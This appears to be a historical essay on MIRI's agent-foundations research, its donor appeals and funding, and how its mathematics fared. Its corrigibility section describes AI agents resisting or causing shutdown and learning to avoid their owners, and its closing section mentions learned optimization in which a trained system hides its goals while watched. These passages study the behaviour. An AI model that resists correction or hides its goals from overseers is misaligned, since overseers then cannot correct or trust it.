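The two sides also disagreed about whether people could learn much about strong systems from weak ones. Steinhardt expected developers to meet the important problems early, because a fragile system wouldn't work. Yudkowsky expected the worst failures to appear only after an AI had begun to improve itself. The answer affects Steinhardt's sliding scale, Amodei's hope for early failures and the value of any test.

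Finally, they disagreed about whether a very capable AI would become an agent with goals even if its designers didn't intend it to. Yudkowsky thought it probably would, because he expected AI to help build AI. Steinhardt doubted that systems below human level would much affect how their successors were developed. If he was right, people would control AI design for longer, and MIRI's work on how an agent can trust its successor could wait.

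## The case put to donors and what they gave

MIRI depended on donations, so it also had to persuade people who would never check its proofs. It sought these donors mainly among effective altruists and readers of Less Wrong. In June 2013, Muehlhauser made the case to effective altruists in writing and openly acknowledged its weakest step.

### The argument of June 2013

Muehlhauser's post for MIRI, *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism*, starts from the philosopher Nick Beckstead's argument, in his dissertation, that humanity could survive for billions of years, so our actions matter most for how they affect the course of that long future. Muehlhauser added that machine superintelligence was probably inevitable, and that its values might override every other trend. He compared this to sending a probe to distant solar systems that will soon be permanently out of reach, so that people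 on Earth can affect them only by changing what is in the probe.

Beckstead suggested a way of setting out the argument in steps, without necessarily endorsing it, and Muehlhauser put it in a footnote. In slightly simpler words:

1. To a first approximation, the future of humanity is all that matters.
2. That future depends far more on how machine intelligence develops than on anything else.
3. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of any project that makes machine intelligence develop better.
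4. Friendly AI research is the most promising way to do that.
5. So there is a very strong presumption in favour of Friendly AI research.

Beckstead's dissertation examined the first step, and Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence* dealt at length with the second. Muehlhauser thought the fourth was "the most dubious part of the argument" and the least explored.

The size of the future can hide this weakness. Suppose a good future is worth $V$ lives and a donation raises the chance of getting it by $\Delta p$, so that the donation saves $V\,\Delta p$ lives on average. With invented numbers, if $V$ is $10^{16}$ and $\Delta p$ is one in a trillion, the donation saves 10,000 lives. If the same money spent on malaria nets saves one life, the nets lose badly. But a donor choosing between Friendly AI research and some other way of improving the long-run future has to compare

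$$\frac{V\,\Delta p_{\text{Friendly AI}}}{V\,\Delta p_{\text{other}}}=\frac{\Delta p_{\text{Friendly AI}}}{\Delta p_{\text{other}}},$$

and $V$ cancels. However large the future is, it gives no reason to prefer one of these projects to the other. It also magnifies mistakes, since research that made things slightly worse would do enormous harm.

Muehlhauser named strategic research on AI risk, better technological forecasting, improving science in general, and spreading effective altruism and rationality as competing uses for the money. He added that there were "many others". MIRI had just reduced the share of its own budget that went to strategic research and handed rationality training to CFAR, so donors could reasonably ask why they should rank these causes as MIRI did.

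Muehlhauser also listed objections to the earlier steps. A donor might be risk-averse and prefer saving 1,000 people for certain to a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion. Ordinary good works might also have large effects later. Curing iodine deficiency in India, for example, might produce thousands more first-rate thinkers within two generations, some of whom could help humanity through a dangerous century. He thought this unlikely and offered it only as an illustration.

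The five steps do not mention mathematics or MIRI, so a donor could accept all of them and still think that Friendly AI research should begin with philosophy, or that somebody else should do it. MIRI had to argue for those points separately. Muehlhauser called the post a sketch and said that he and others would later expand on it and examine the objections.

### "Tractable, urgent, and uncrowded"

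In April 2014 Muehlhauser published a shorter version, *Why MIRI?*, written for a forthcoming book on effective altruism. It keeps the first two steps but replaces the fourth, about which he had expressed doubt, with MIRI's claim that Friendly AI research was "tractable, urgent, and uncrowded". It does not repeat his doubt.

*Tractable* meant that MIRI's staff and workshop guests were making "clear conceptual progress" on its open problems. A few months later, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) went further, claiming that the results since April 2013 demonstrated that the agenda was "highly tractable". Those results showed that mathematicians could prove things about the problems MIRI had chosen, but they would have told a doubtful donor little about whether those problems mattered for real AI.

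To show that the work is *urgent*, the profile cites surveys of AI scientists, and MIRI's own estimates, that put smarter-than-human AI in the second half of the century "if not sooner". It also repeats MIRI's point that such mathematics often takes decades of sequential work. But if AI arrives in 2070 and the mathematics takes 30 years, researchers can begin in 2040. The case for starting in 2014 therefore depends on the chance that AI arrives much earlier than expected, which the profile also mentions. In a survey that Open Philanthropy cited in 2015, many AI researchers gave a 10 percent chance that within ten years machines would do most human jobs as well as a typical person.

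The field was *uncrowded* because perhaps fewer than five people in the world were explicitly devoted to Friendly AI research full time. That same month, MIRI said it employed three. The count depends heavily on how one defines Friendly AI research, and a narrower definition makes the field look emptier. Still, the first few people in a field can usually find easier and more important problems than the hundredth can, so a small number is attractive to a donor who already thinks the field worthwhile.

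The 2014 version also changed what our influence on the far future had to pass through, from "the development of machine superintelligence" to, largely, the "technical design" of the first self-improving AIs. Laws, treaties and the choice of who builds the machine affect its development, but they affect its design only indirectly. The new wording therefore favours technical research before the profile gives any reason to prefer it. The profile does acknowledge that work on altruism, reasoning and global coordination will "play a role".

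### What GiveWell told donors

Many effective altruists followed GiveWell's advice, and GiveWell did not recommend MIRI. GiveWell (2010) said that the institute was not "a strong opportunity for a donor to accomplish good". In his 2012 essay, Karnofsky wrote that people had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the institute, and that GiveWell still had no plans to recommend it. The other GiveWell staff agreed with that conclusion, though not necessarily with each of his arguments.

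He went further and said that withholding money would probably help the institute's mission more than donating. He thought its approach might increase the danger from AI, and that losing donations would give it a reason to improve, though he did not want it to lose all its funding. He suggested that donors who cared about human extinction could put their money into a fund earmarked for the cause until a better organisation appeared. He rejected the argument that they should support the institute because nobody else was working on the problem, an argument similar to the "uncrowded" one made in 2014.

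Apart from his technical objections, Karnofsky criticised how the institute was run. It had few impressive endorsements. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, without achievements to show it. In 2009 somebody had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. After reading a draft, Muehlhauser said he generally either agreed with the complaints, especially those about past competence, or thought the institute had failed to answer them clearly. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour.

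The argument continued in private emails in early 2014, which Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) later published in edited form. Karnofsky said that he cared about future people as much as present ones, but had no idea how likely humanity was to colonise the stars, or what a donation could do about it. He did understand how to do good in Africa. He compared a donor in this position to a dentist who wants to spend next week helping Africa but knows nothing about it. He would tell the dentist to spend the week working as a dentist.

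Yudkowsky found this baffling at first. He thought it "entirely reasonable" to believe that the best charity for the far future was not MIRI and had never even heard of extinction risk. But he thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence if that charity was also the one that saved the most lives per dollar now by well-studied means. Karnofsky replied that he had never claimed the same charity was best at both. His claim was about what people should do when they understand one cause and not the other. Yudkowsky called that "vastly more reasonable", though not necessarily true.

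The dentist comparison fits time better than money. A dentist can't give his week to someone with more relevant skills, but a donor can give her money to someone who knows more, as people do when they follow GiveWell. She could also use the kind of fund Karnofsky proposed in 2012.

Karnofsky thought that someone without a technical background could read all of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, talk at length with MIRI's staff, and still reasonably remain unconvinced by their views on AI. In his view, to consider MIRI an outstanding place to give, a donor would generally need either to know its people much better than he did or to have made a serious effort to get the best criticisms from people who knew about AI.

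Muehlhauser thought that outsiders had good reason to doubt MIRI. Few of them had 5,000 hours to study the subject, so they had to use quick tests, such as whether accomplished academics agreed with MIRI, whether its researchers had normal credentials, and whether it submitted its arguments to peer review. His answer to each of these questions was "Mostly, no". By his account, Yudkowsky's usual reaction was to carry on with the research and hope that enough people understood it to fund it. Muehlhauser thought it critical that MIRI do better on these tests, and took on that work himself. Mathematical papers could help MIRI do so even if the mathematics turned out to be useless for AI, because journals and conferences will review a theorem on its merits.

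GiveWell was by then looking for expert criticism itself. Karnofsky (2013), in *Possible Global Catastrophic Risks*, had taken up the wider subject on its blog in May 2013. For GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), an analyst and Steinhardt interviewed the head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. GiveWell also spoke to the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich that spring. According to Open Philanthropy, it mainly wanted to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. GiveWell's *Potential global catastrophic risk focus areas*, from June, was still exploring whether to get involved in such risks at all. It then paused the work on AI when it heard that there would soon be a conference on the subject. (Its offshoot Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016.)

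### What MIRI raised

Donations rose in 2013 despite Karnofsky's advice, although nobody can say what they would have been without it. MIRI's fundraising review covers March 2013 to February 2014:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jed McCaleb, in the cryptocurrency XRP | $525,000 |
| Peter Thiel | $250,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $100,000 |
| Other individuals, with their employers' matching gifts | $690,000 |
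| Donated goods and services | $89,000 |
| Schemes such as a credit card that pays a share to charity | $5,000 |
| Grants | $0 |

Three men gave just over half of the total. McCaleb, who created the Ripple payment system that uses XRP, was a new donor. CoinDesk's *Ripple Creator Donates $500k in XRP to Artificial Intelligence Research Charity* reported that his gift was the largest in the institute's history. Its dollar value was uncertain because XRP's price moved so much. By late March 2014, MIRI had sold about a quarter of its XRP for some $227,000. Muehlhauser later said this one donation had let the research programme move faster than he had planned.

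MIRI raised much of the rest in matching drives, in which large donors promise to add to what others give. In the summer appeal, Muehlhauser (2013) pointed to the effective altruism argument, six new research papers and the workshops, and offered to match donations dollar for dollar, up to $200,000. MIRI reached the full $400,000, including the match, on 15 August, the last day of what was then its largest fundraiser. Thiel matched the winter drive, and MIRI offered new large donors a three-to-one match, so a first gift of $5,000 brought in $20,000 in total. That drive finished three weeks early.

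MIRI set a "stretch" target of $1.7 million for the year from March 2014. On 6 May it took part in SV Gives, a one-day fundraiser, and reported about $110,000 in donations and $61,000 in matching money and prizes, a total it later put at about $175,000. It had begun applying for grants in late 2013, but in its mid-2014 plan it did not expect to win much that year and treated the applications as practice. It also had little hope of corporate sponsors because its work had "little near-term commercial relevance", which fits its argument that industry would not do the research unprompted.

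MIRI missed the target. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) gives contributions of $1,237,557 for the calendar year, about 73 percent of $1.7 million. The main sources were:

- About $400,000 from the summer drive, half of it matching money from Tallinn, Edwin Evans and Rick Schwall.
- About $200,000 from the winter drive, half of it from the Thiel Foundation. MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) thanked more than 80 donors for it.
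- About $175,000 from SV Gives.
- About $150,000 more from the Thiel Foundation.
- About $105,000 from McCaleb.

Muehlhauser said that soon after setting the goal, MIRI decided to concentrate on recruiting, which he thought was the right choice. The decision can't have come very soon, though, since the mid-2014 plan still listed heavy fundraising among MIRI's top three goals. Muehlhauser also noted that donations, excluding McCaleb's large gifts, grew slightly from 2013 to 2014.

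MIRI's tax filings show that it was not short of money. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* gives these figures by calendar year, rounded here:

| Year | Contributions | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $1.01 million | $1.31 million | $0.75 million |
| 2013 | $1.33 million | $0.70 million | $1.78 million |
| 2014 | $1.24 million | $0.95 million | $2.19 million |
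| 2015 | $1.58 million | $1.65 million | $2.26 million |

At the end of 2014, MIRI had enough money to cover more than two years of spending at that year's rate. Muehlhauser said the research programme had grown less than he wanted, mostly because he had too few staff to start new recruiting efforts. A donor in 2014 was therefore mostly paying for later research. Such a reserve helps with recruiting, since researchers are more likely to leave a university for a charity that can promise them several years' salary.

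In 2015 MIRI received its first institutional grant, not counting earlier support from the Thiel Foundation, which Thiel himself funds. The grant came from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston organisation that Tallinn had helped to found. Elon Musk had given FLI $10 million to distribute to researchers, and according to Open Philanthropy, more than 300 applicants asked for a total of nearly $100 million. In *2015 in review*, Malo (2016) traced the growing interest that year to Bostrom's book and an FLI conference. In *2015 MIRI summer fundraiser*, Soares (2015) reported that 263 individual donors had given $631,957, another record.

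### What the donors were paying for

In early 2014 MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 why they had donated, and about 35 replied. Nearly all of them said they gave at least partly because they thought MIRI's mission was highly important. About half also said they were excited about the new focus on technical research and its results.

The mathematics attracted some donors, or at least pleased them. But donors can be excited by a new theorem without agreeing that mathematics should come before strategy, and these donors were writing to the charity they had just supported. The half who didn't mention the research may have liked it too. MIRI would have learned more by asking donors whether they would have given as much for strategic research.

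Twenty-one of the respondents first found MIRI through Yudkowsky's blog posts, and four through his Harry Potter novel. MIRI found it very difficult to recruit donors who had not already spent a long time around effective altruism, rationality or worries about AI, so it decided to send new contacts to those communities before asking them for money. The June 2013 argument therefore mostly reached people who already accepted a good deal of it.

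An anonymous donor explained the decision to give in MIRI's *Donor Story #1* (2014). The donor had become convinced on Less Wrong that unfriendly AI was a pressing problem, and later looked at MIRI's papers mainly as a check. Karnofsky's 2012 essay was one of the donor's biggest reasons for trusting MIRI, because several of its objections seemed "transparently foolish" and Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky rejected them for much the same reasons the donor had. The donor respected Karnofsky, and so concluded that even very intelligent people misunderstood the problem and that few organisations could be trusted with it. The donor gave after four months of thought, prompted by the summer matching drive.

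The donor wanted to fund Friendly AI research and trusted Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Bostrom to do it sensibly. The story contains no argument for putting mathematics ahead of strategy or philosophy. MIRI chose the story for publication, and people whom Karnofsky had persuaded to stop giving were unlikely to send in a story.

Karnofsky (2016) had a different impression of MIRI's supporters, recalling that most of those he met argued mainly that the goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. Someone who reasons this way has little need to ask which research works best, because any research with some chance of success will do. Yudkowsky, MIRI's senior researcher, rejected the argument, as Karnofsky had noted in 2012. If Karnofsky's impression was right, many donors gave for a reason that Yudkowsky thought was bad.

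Less is known about why the largest donors gave. In 2012 Karnofsky doubted that Thiel shared the institute's specific views, since Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, and suggested that he might be giving because of the Singularity Summit. The Summit can't have been his only reason, because he kept giving after the institute sold it, but he may still have wanted to encourage ambitious technology. Tallinn had supported the institute before it turned to mathematics, and he also helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, which did other kinds of work on the same dangers. Both men backed MIRI before and after the change, which suggests that their support did not depend much on putting mathematics first.

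Some of the money did not reflect donors' opinions of MIRI. About $63,000 of the $175,000 from SV Gives was prizes and matching funds from donors who, MIRI said, would not normally have given to it.

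## Whether the mathematics proved useful for building safe AI

Donors who gave to MIRI in 2013 and 2014 were betting that early theory would make later AI safer. People can now partly check whether they were right, but what counts as success depends on how the mathematics was supposed to help.

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) groups the arguments for this kind of research into four. The research might produce useful by-products, make people less confused, yield a specification exact enough to build from, or help people predict how advanced AI will behave. If it yielded such a specification, someone should eventually use it in a real system. Reduced confusion is harder to detect because it would mainly affect which problems later researchers chose and which bad ideas they dropped. A proof that some tempting design cannot work would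 also count as a useful result.

In the 2015 post *MIRI's Approach*, MIRI asked readers to imagine a Jupiter-sized computer with the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to program it. Its model of the world would have to include something recognisable as carbon atoms and keep track of them even after the computer discovered that atoms are made of smaller things. MIRI hoped that work on such problems would produce something like probability theory, which helps engineers see where a system will fail even though none of them builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner. It didn't expect anyone to run the solutions themselves. MIRI thought such results would be useful "no matter how the generally intelligent machines of the future are designed", a bold claim that the rise of deep learning has tested.

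### What became of the 2013 problems

Fallenstein's "parametric polymorphism", a device that lets an agent trust a successor with the same theory, came closest to software. In 2015 she and Ramana Kumar built a version of it in HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs. An outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done this, but noted that the pair had not tried it on any self-modifying program. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares agreed and reported that the follow-up was slow because HOL needed work. He added that MIRI wanted to encourage specialists in program verification to work towards tools for systems that change themselves, and that nobody there wanted to build practical AI out of theorem provers.

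The work on programs that read each other's code also came closer to describing real computers, which have limited resources. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) belatedly announced Andrew Critch's paper on cooperation between programs with such limits. The paper relies on a version of Löb's theorem for these programs.

Christiano's way around the paradoxes of self-reference proved useful in game theory. Suppose two players play each other repeatedly, each trying to learn the other's strategy. Each should start by giving some probability to the strategy the other is actually using, a condition game theorists call a "grain of truth". But if both players reason about each other, the strategies they consider must include ones as complicated as their own, and it was unclear how any set of strategies could meet that requirement.

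Christiano, Fallenstein and Jessica Taylor had described a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that indicates whether a program will output 1 with probability above $p$, even when the program queries the oracle itself. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle's output may be random, which avoids the paradox. Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used such oracles to construct a suitable list of strategies. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* (2016) described this as resolving a longstanding open problem, although no computer can run a reflective oracle exactly.

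Soares reported in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem while working on something else, and promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Outsiders can't judge the solution without the proof. In 2025, Demski and his colleagues were still working on the version for agents that use probabilities.

### Logical induction

MIRI's best-known result concerns what a reasoner should believe about mathematics it hasn't had time to work out. Ordinary probability theory gives little help because it requires anyone who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic to be certain of everything that follows from them, including the $10^{100}$th digit of π. A sensible person would give each possible digit about 10 percent.

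By early 2016 MIRI had two partial methods. One kept probabilities consistent with known logical relations, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never added up to more than 1. The other learned statistical patterns, such as the even spread of π's digits. Soares recalled that the simplest versions of the two were incompatible. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI then found a method that did both, which MIRI (2016) announced in advance as a "breakthrough".

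Their idea is to treat beliefs as prices. Every mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for the sentence on day $n$ is the share's price that day. A theorem prover publishes new proofs as time passes, and traders, which are programs that run reasonably fast, buy and sell. Let $V_n^W(T)$ be the value of trader $T$'s position on day $n$ in a possible world $W$ that is consistent with everything proved so far. The trader *exploits* the market if

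$$\inf_{n,W} V_n^W(T) > -\infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sup_{n,W} V_n^W(T) = \infty,$$

that is, if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are not. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit.

This condition has many consequences. For example, if the price of "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" stayed at 15 cents for large $n$, a trader could keep selling these shares and would pay out on only about one in ten, for an average profit of 5 cents a share. By staking a small part of its money each time, its wealth would grow without limit. So the price has to settle near 10 cents, long before anyone calculates the digits.

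A logical inductor also learns about its own beliefs. One example is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 30 cents", which is like the one in the 2013 draft on probabilistic truth. If the price is clearly below 30 cents, the sentence is true and buyers profit; if it is clearly above, the sentence is false and sellers profit. Over a long series of such sentences, the price must therefore approach 30 cents. Traders can't exploit a price of 30 cents, because the rules make them change their orders gradually as the price changes, so they can't switch from buying to selling at one exact point.

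Unlike the 2013 result, logical induction comes with an algorithm, and its reasoner learns to trust its own future beliefs. But the reasoner only makes predictions. It has no goals and does not choose actions or build successors, so it is not the worked example of a self-modifying agent that Yudkowsky had asked for.

The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. Each day it has to consider more traders and search for prices that limit their profits. When reviewers complained about the running time of one of its predecessors, Soares answered that "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable" to him, and that this was progress because earlier theories of ideal induction were not computable.

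The more serious limitation is that the guarantees apply to the long run and ensure almost nothing on any particular day. One reviewer of the earlier work pointed out that a reasoner could meet such a standard and still be certain today of something it had not proved, provided it would correct itself later. By contrast, a weaker reasoner that missed some patterns but was appropriately uncertain might be safe. This criticism also applies to logical induction, and anyone deciding whether to switch on a particular machine would want an answer to it.

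### From the off switch to corrigibility

The shutdown problem became a research subject of its own, which Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong named "corrigibility" in a paper from the mid-2010s. An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off, even though its goals would normally give it reasons to resist. The four researchers examined ways of making an agent indifferent to its shutdown button and found that none did everything they wanted.

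Yudkowsky regarded even this as progress. In an email that Soares published, he wrote that Armstrong's first proposal for indifference had "completely failed to work", but that a student who had seen it fail would know not to make the same mistake. He described three steps for the field, the first of which MIRI had taken by 2016: recognise that indifference is an open problem, solve it assuming unlimited computing power, and much later find a version that works with the machine learning methods then in use.

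Orseau and Armstrong went directly to learning systems. Consider a robot whose owners often have to fetch it back when it works outdoors. It might learn that going outdoors pays badly, or that it should avoid its owners. The common method of Q-learning updates the estimated value $Q$ of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and $s'$ is the next situation. The formula uses the best action the robot *could* take next, whatever its owners actually made it do, so interruptions don't drag the estimate down. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that really followed, and needs a small change to get the same protection.

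This is a neat result about real algorithms, and the Future of Humanity Institute counted over a hundred media articles that mentioned the paper. But the paper treats the interruption as coming from outside the world the agent is learning about, and Yudkowsky had rejected that kind of boundary when Steinhardt proposed it.

Researchers around Stuart Russell at Berkeley suggested a different remedy, which is to keep the machine unsure of what people want. Let $U$ be the value to a person of some action the machine is considering. If the person knows $U$ and will switch the machine off whenever $U$ is negative, then

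$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0),$$

so the machine does at least as well by leaving the switch alone as by acting at once or shutting itself down. If $U$ is equally likely to be 10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average and waiting for the person is worth 5. The advantage disappears once the machine feels sure of $U$, and it may feel sure and be wrong. It can also disappear if the person makes mistakes.

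In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley made the difficulty more precise. He proved that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button, even when this sets back their other goals. He suggested dropping one of the conditions, the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes, and he and others have trained simple agents in small simulated worlds based on this idea. Work on corrigibility has arguably been more successful than work on the other problems MIRI was discussing in 2013. It produced a concept that people outside MIRI use, some limited impossibility results, and experiments on learning systems. But it has not yet produced an off switch that is known to be safe from interference by a very capable planner.

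### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research in detail when deciding whether to fund it. MIRI submitted five results that it considered among its best from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, it gave some preference to work by newer staff. Four of the results dealt with uncertainty about logical facts, and the fifth was Fallenstein and Kumar's work in HOL.

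Four technical advisers reviewed the first four papers, with two advisers reading each paper. They were Christiano, Steinhardt, Amodei and Christopher Olah, a researcher on neural networks. Two of them had argued against MIRI in October 2013 and a third had helped to invent its mathematics, so the panel knew the subject well but already had views on it. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews. The fifth result, logical induction, was still unwritten and confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy programme officer, heard it presented and assessed it. Dewey spent about 100 more hours trying to understand the research agenda. He, Karnofsky, Beckstead and the technical advisers then met for a day to discuss MIRI's research.

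Most reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the HOL paper a notable exception. The advisers thought the work in total amounted to roughly what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Christiano was the most optimistic of them.

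One adviser's idea of good research shows how different their standards were. Suppose an AI is choosing between two actions that are both really worth 0, and its noisy estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If it takes the higher estimate at face value, it will expect to gain

$$\tfrac34(1)+\tfrac14(-1)=\tfrac12,$$

when it should expect nothing. Q-learning is overoptimistic in this way. "Double Q-learning" cures it by choosing the action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another, and the cure also worked in deep networks. The adviser wanted more research like this, on whether an existing kind of system behaves reasonably. Soares liked it too, but thought the machine learning field would do it without MIRI's help.

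He thought most of the disagreement came from two other questions. He was more pessimistic about making a very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI people built first.

Before the review, MIRI predicted that readers with so little time would probably be unimpressed, whether or not it had made real progress. If MIRI was right, the bad reviews are weak evidence against the research. But then a donor has very little to judge the research by apart from MIRI's own opinion of it.

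Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 instead. Its reasons for making the grant included MIRI's early writing on the problem of giving AI the right values, and the possibility that the reviewers were wrong. In 2017 it granted $3.75 million over three years, partly because a respected machine learning researcher had reviewed logical induction very favourably. No outside academic had assessed that result in the 2016 review.

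### Dewey's doubts

In 2017, Dewey estimated about a 20 percent chance that this research would significantly help people build safe advanced AI if it reached maturity while hardly anyone did other kinds of safety research. Allowing for the other research, he put the chance at 10 percent.

He agreed with much of MIRI's case, including that AIXI and Solomonoff induction were unsatisfactory and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. His main objection was that he could find no example of a complete set of axioms for reasoning that had helped anyone design, repair or even explain a working AI system. AIXI, the obvious candidate, had given two accomplished researchers some inspiration but had not been applied to real systems. He also thought that if the work were very promising, more AI researchers would have become advocates, since several had taken up MIRI's other topics, such as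 corrigibility.

Dewey preferred training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of. Such a system could check with people in unfamiliar situations, and it wouldn't need a perfect model of human judgement to recognise that its user would not want to be killed. He conceded that very little work had been done on whether this approach would still be safe for a system much more capable than a person.

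Soares replied that he thought a flawed AI would usually just not work, or its makers would see that it was unsafe and have no idea how to fix it. He did not expect a catastrophe in the typical case. He was worried about small early decisions that are hard to undo. In the 1970s, for example, the designers of the programming language C marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length. Programs that misjudge where the text ends can overwrite other memory, and attackers were still exploiting this decades later. Soares also thought that AIXI had had little influence because it mostly combined ideas the field already used, and that Bayesian reasoning was a better example of useful theory.

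In the thread *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a reader quoted another defence, that the field should support research based on a range of assumptions and that no other group was exploring MIRI's. Dewey reached a similar practical conclusion despite his 10 percent estimate. He wanted the work to continue because hardly anyone else would fund it, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size to do it.

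### MIRI's own judgements

MIRI's next account of its research focused almost entirely on reducing confusion. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that machine learning researchers don't use logical induction and are "not supposed to". He was excited that someone could now write down a theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical facts, which nobody could do a few years earlier. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said in the same update that without the idea of deconfusion, most of MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane".

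Logical induction meets this standard. But the people who were confused also decide whether they have become less confused, and Soares admitted that the evidence consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. Outsiders soon had even less to judge by, because MIRI decided to keep most new results private. It feared that a good theory of AI goals might also help people make AI more capable.

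By then MIRI was also building software. In 2017 it had begun looking for a foundation for AI that would be easier to understand than gradient descent, which trains neural networks through repeated small adjustments. This search was the most direct test of Soares's hope that research could change which kind of AI came first.

*2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the research MIRI had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither Nate Soares nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main work. People sometimes misread this as MIRI's verdict on its mathematics. MIRI was still working on the older questions, and the same update praised two new pieces of theory. Garrabrant proposed a way to describe agents without assuming a fixed line between agent and world, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel dealt with a reasoner whose hypotheses are all false, as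 any real AI's are likely to be.

Soares was unsure whether the 2017 project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed. He was more confident that it had been too slow for the time he thought was left. MIRI began cutting back its alignment research around then.

In early 2024 the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI thought the field was very unlikely to progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a late 2023 poll the median MIRI researcher expected AGI in 9 years. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

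### Wrong theory or too little time

A research programme can fail because it runs out of time, even if every theorem is relevant, or because it studies the wrong subject, which more time would not fix. In its 2024 statements, MIRI blamed a lack of time. In 2020, Soares had left open the possibility that the theory behind the later project was at fault. Neither MIRI nor Soares said in these statements that the 2013 mathematics was a mistake.

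Lack of time explains the record less well than MIRI has suggested. If the work had only been too slow, one would expect the results it did produce to be partly useful for the systems that people built. MIRI and its collaborators solved several of the problems they set themselves, some of them elegantly, but the solutions have had little effect on how anyone makes a neural network safe. However, people sometimes find a use for theory long after it is developed, and almost nobody has tried to connect these results to modern systems.

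Deep learning sharpens the disagreement, and both sides can cite it as support. Critics had said that advanced AI probably wouldn't look like a logical reasoner with an explicit utility function. The leading systems are neural networks that learn from enormous amounts of data, and nobody writes down their goals or hypotheses in a form that a theorem could use. The 2016 advisers had thought MIRI's work least likely to help with systems like these. The success of these systems also weakens MIRI's claim that its results would be useful however people designed the machine.

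MIRI replies that deep learning is what it feared. Soares accepted in 2016 that practical advanced AI would almost certainly not be based on logic. Two years later he compared gradient descent to evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced creatures who like ice cream and use birth control. Training might similarly produce a capable AI that pursues something other than what its makers trained it for. If so, its makers need to understand what is going on inside it, and they understand this less well than they would in a system built on a worked-out theory.

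MIRI may have been right that opaque systems are dangerous and wrong that its mathematics was the way to deal with them. The dispute is over whether training, testing and inspection can make an opaque system safe enough without a theory of how it reasons. If they can, building safe AI did not require most of what MIRI was trying to prove; otherwise, it still requires a theory, though perhaps a different one from MIRI's.

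### Agent foundations now

The theory's founders are now among its critics. According to a note in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky both think people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence. They would prefer that humanity first make people smarter and let those people work on the problem. This implies that the research was too hard for the people doing it, which is a much stronger criticism than saying MIRI ran out of time.

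In the same document, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed with the change of strategy. She thought research was still MIRI's comparative advantage, and wanted MIRI to use its experience with theory to help write safety standards, along with more empirical work.

The strongest case for carrying on came from a reader who estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to find an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic concepts. The reader compared them to late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they all assumed that absolute rest existed. Progress was fast once Einstein dropped that assumption. The reader thought people might solve alignment within ten years, and worried that MIRI was treating the failure of its own concepts as the failure of all conceptual work. The warning about drawing conclusions from so few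 attempts is fair, but the comparison with Einstein is less convincing, since a field with no results looks much the same whether or not it is about to have a breakthrough.

MIRI's clearest influence on research into current models came from later, less mathematical work that grew out of this research. In 2019 Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and others described "learned optimization", in which training produces a system that has its own goals and might hide them while its makers are watching. Researchers have since tested versions of their argument on language models. This supports the hope that years spent studying abstract agents would help someone see a problem in real ones, although it doesn't show that they needed the theorems to see it.

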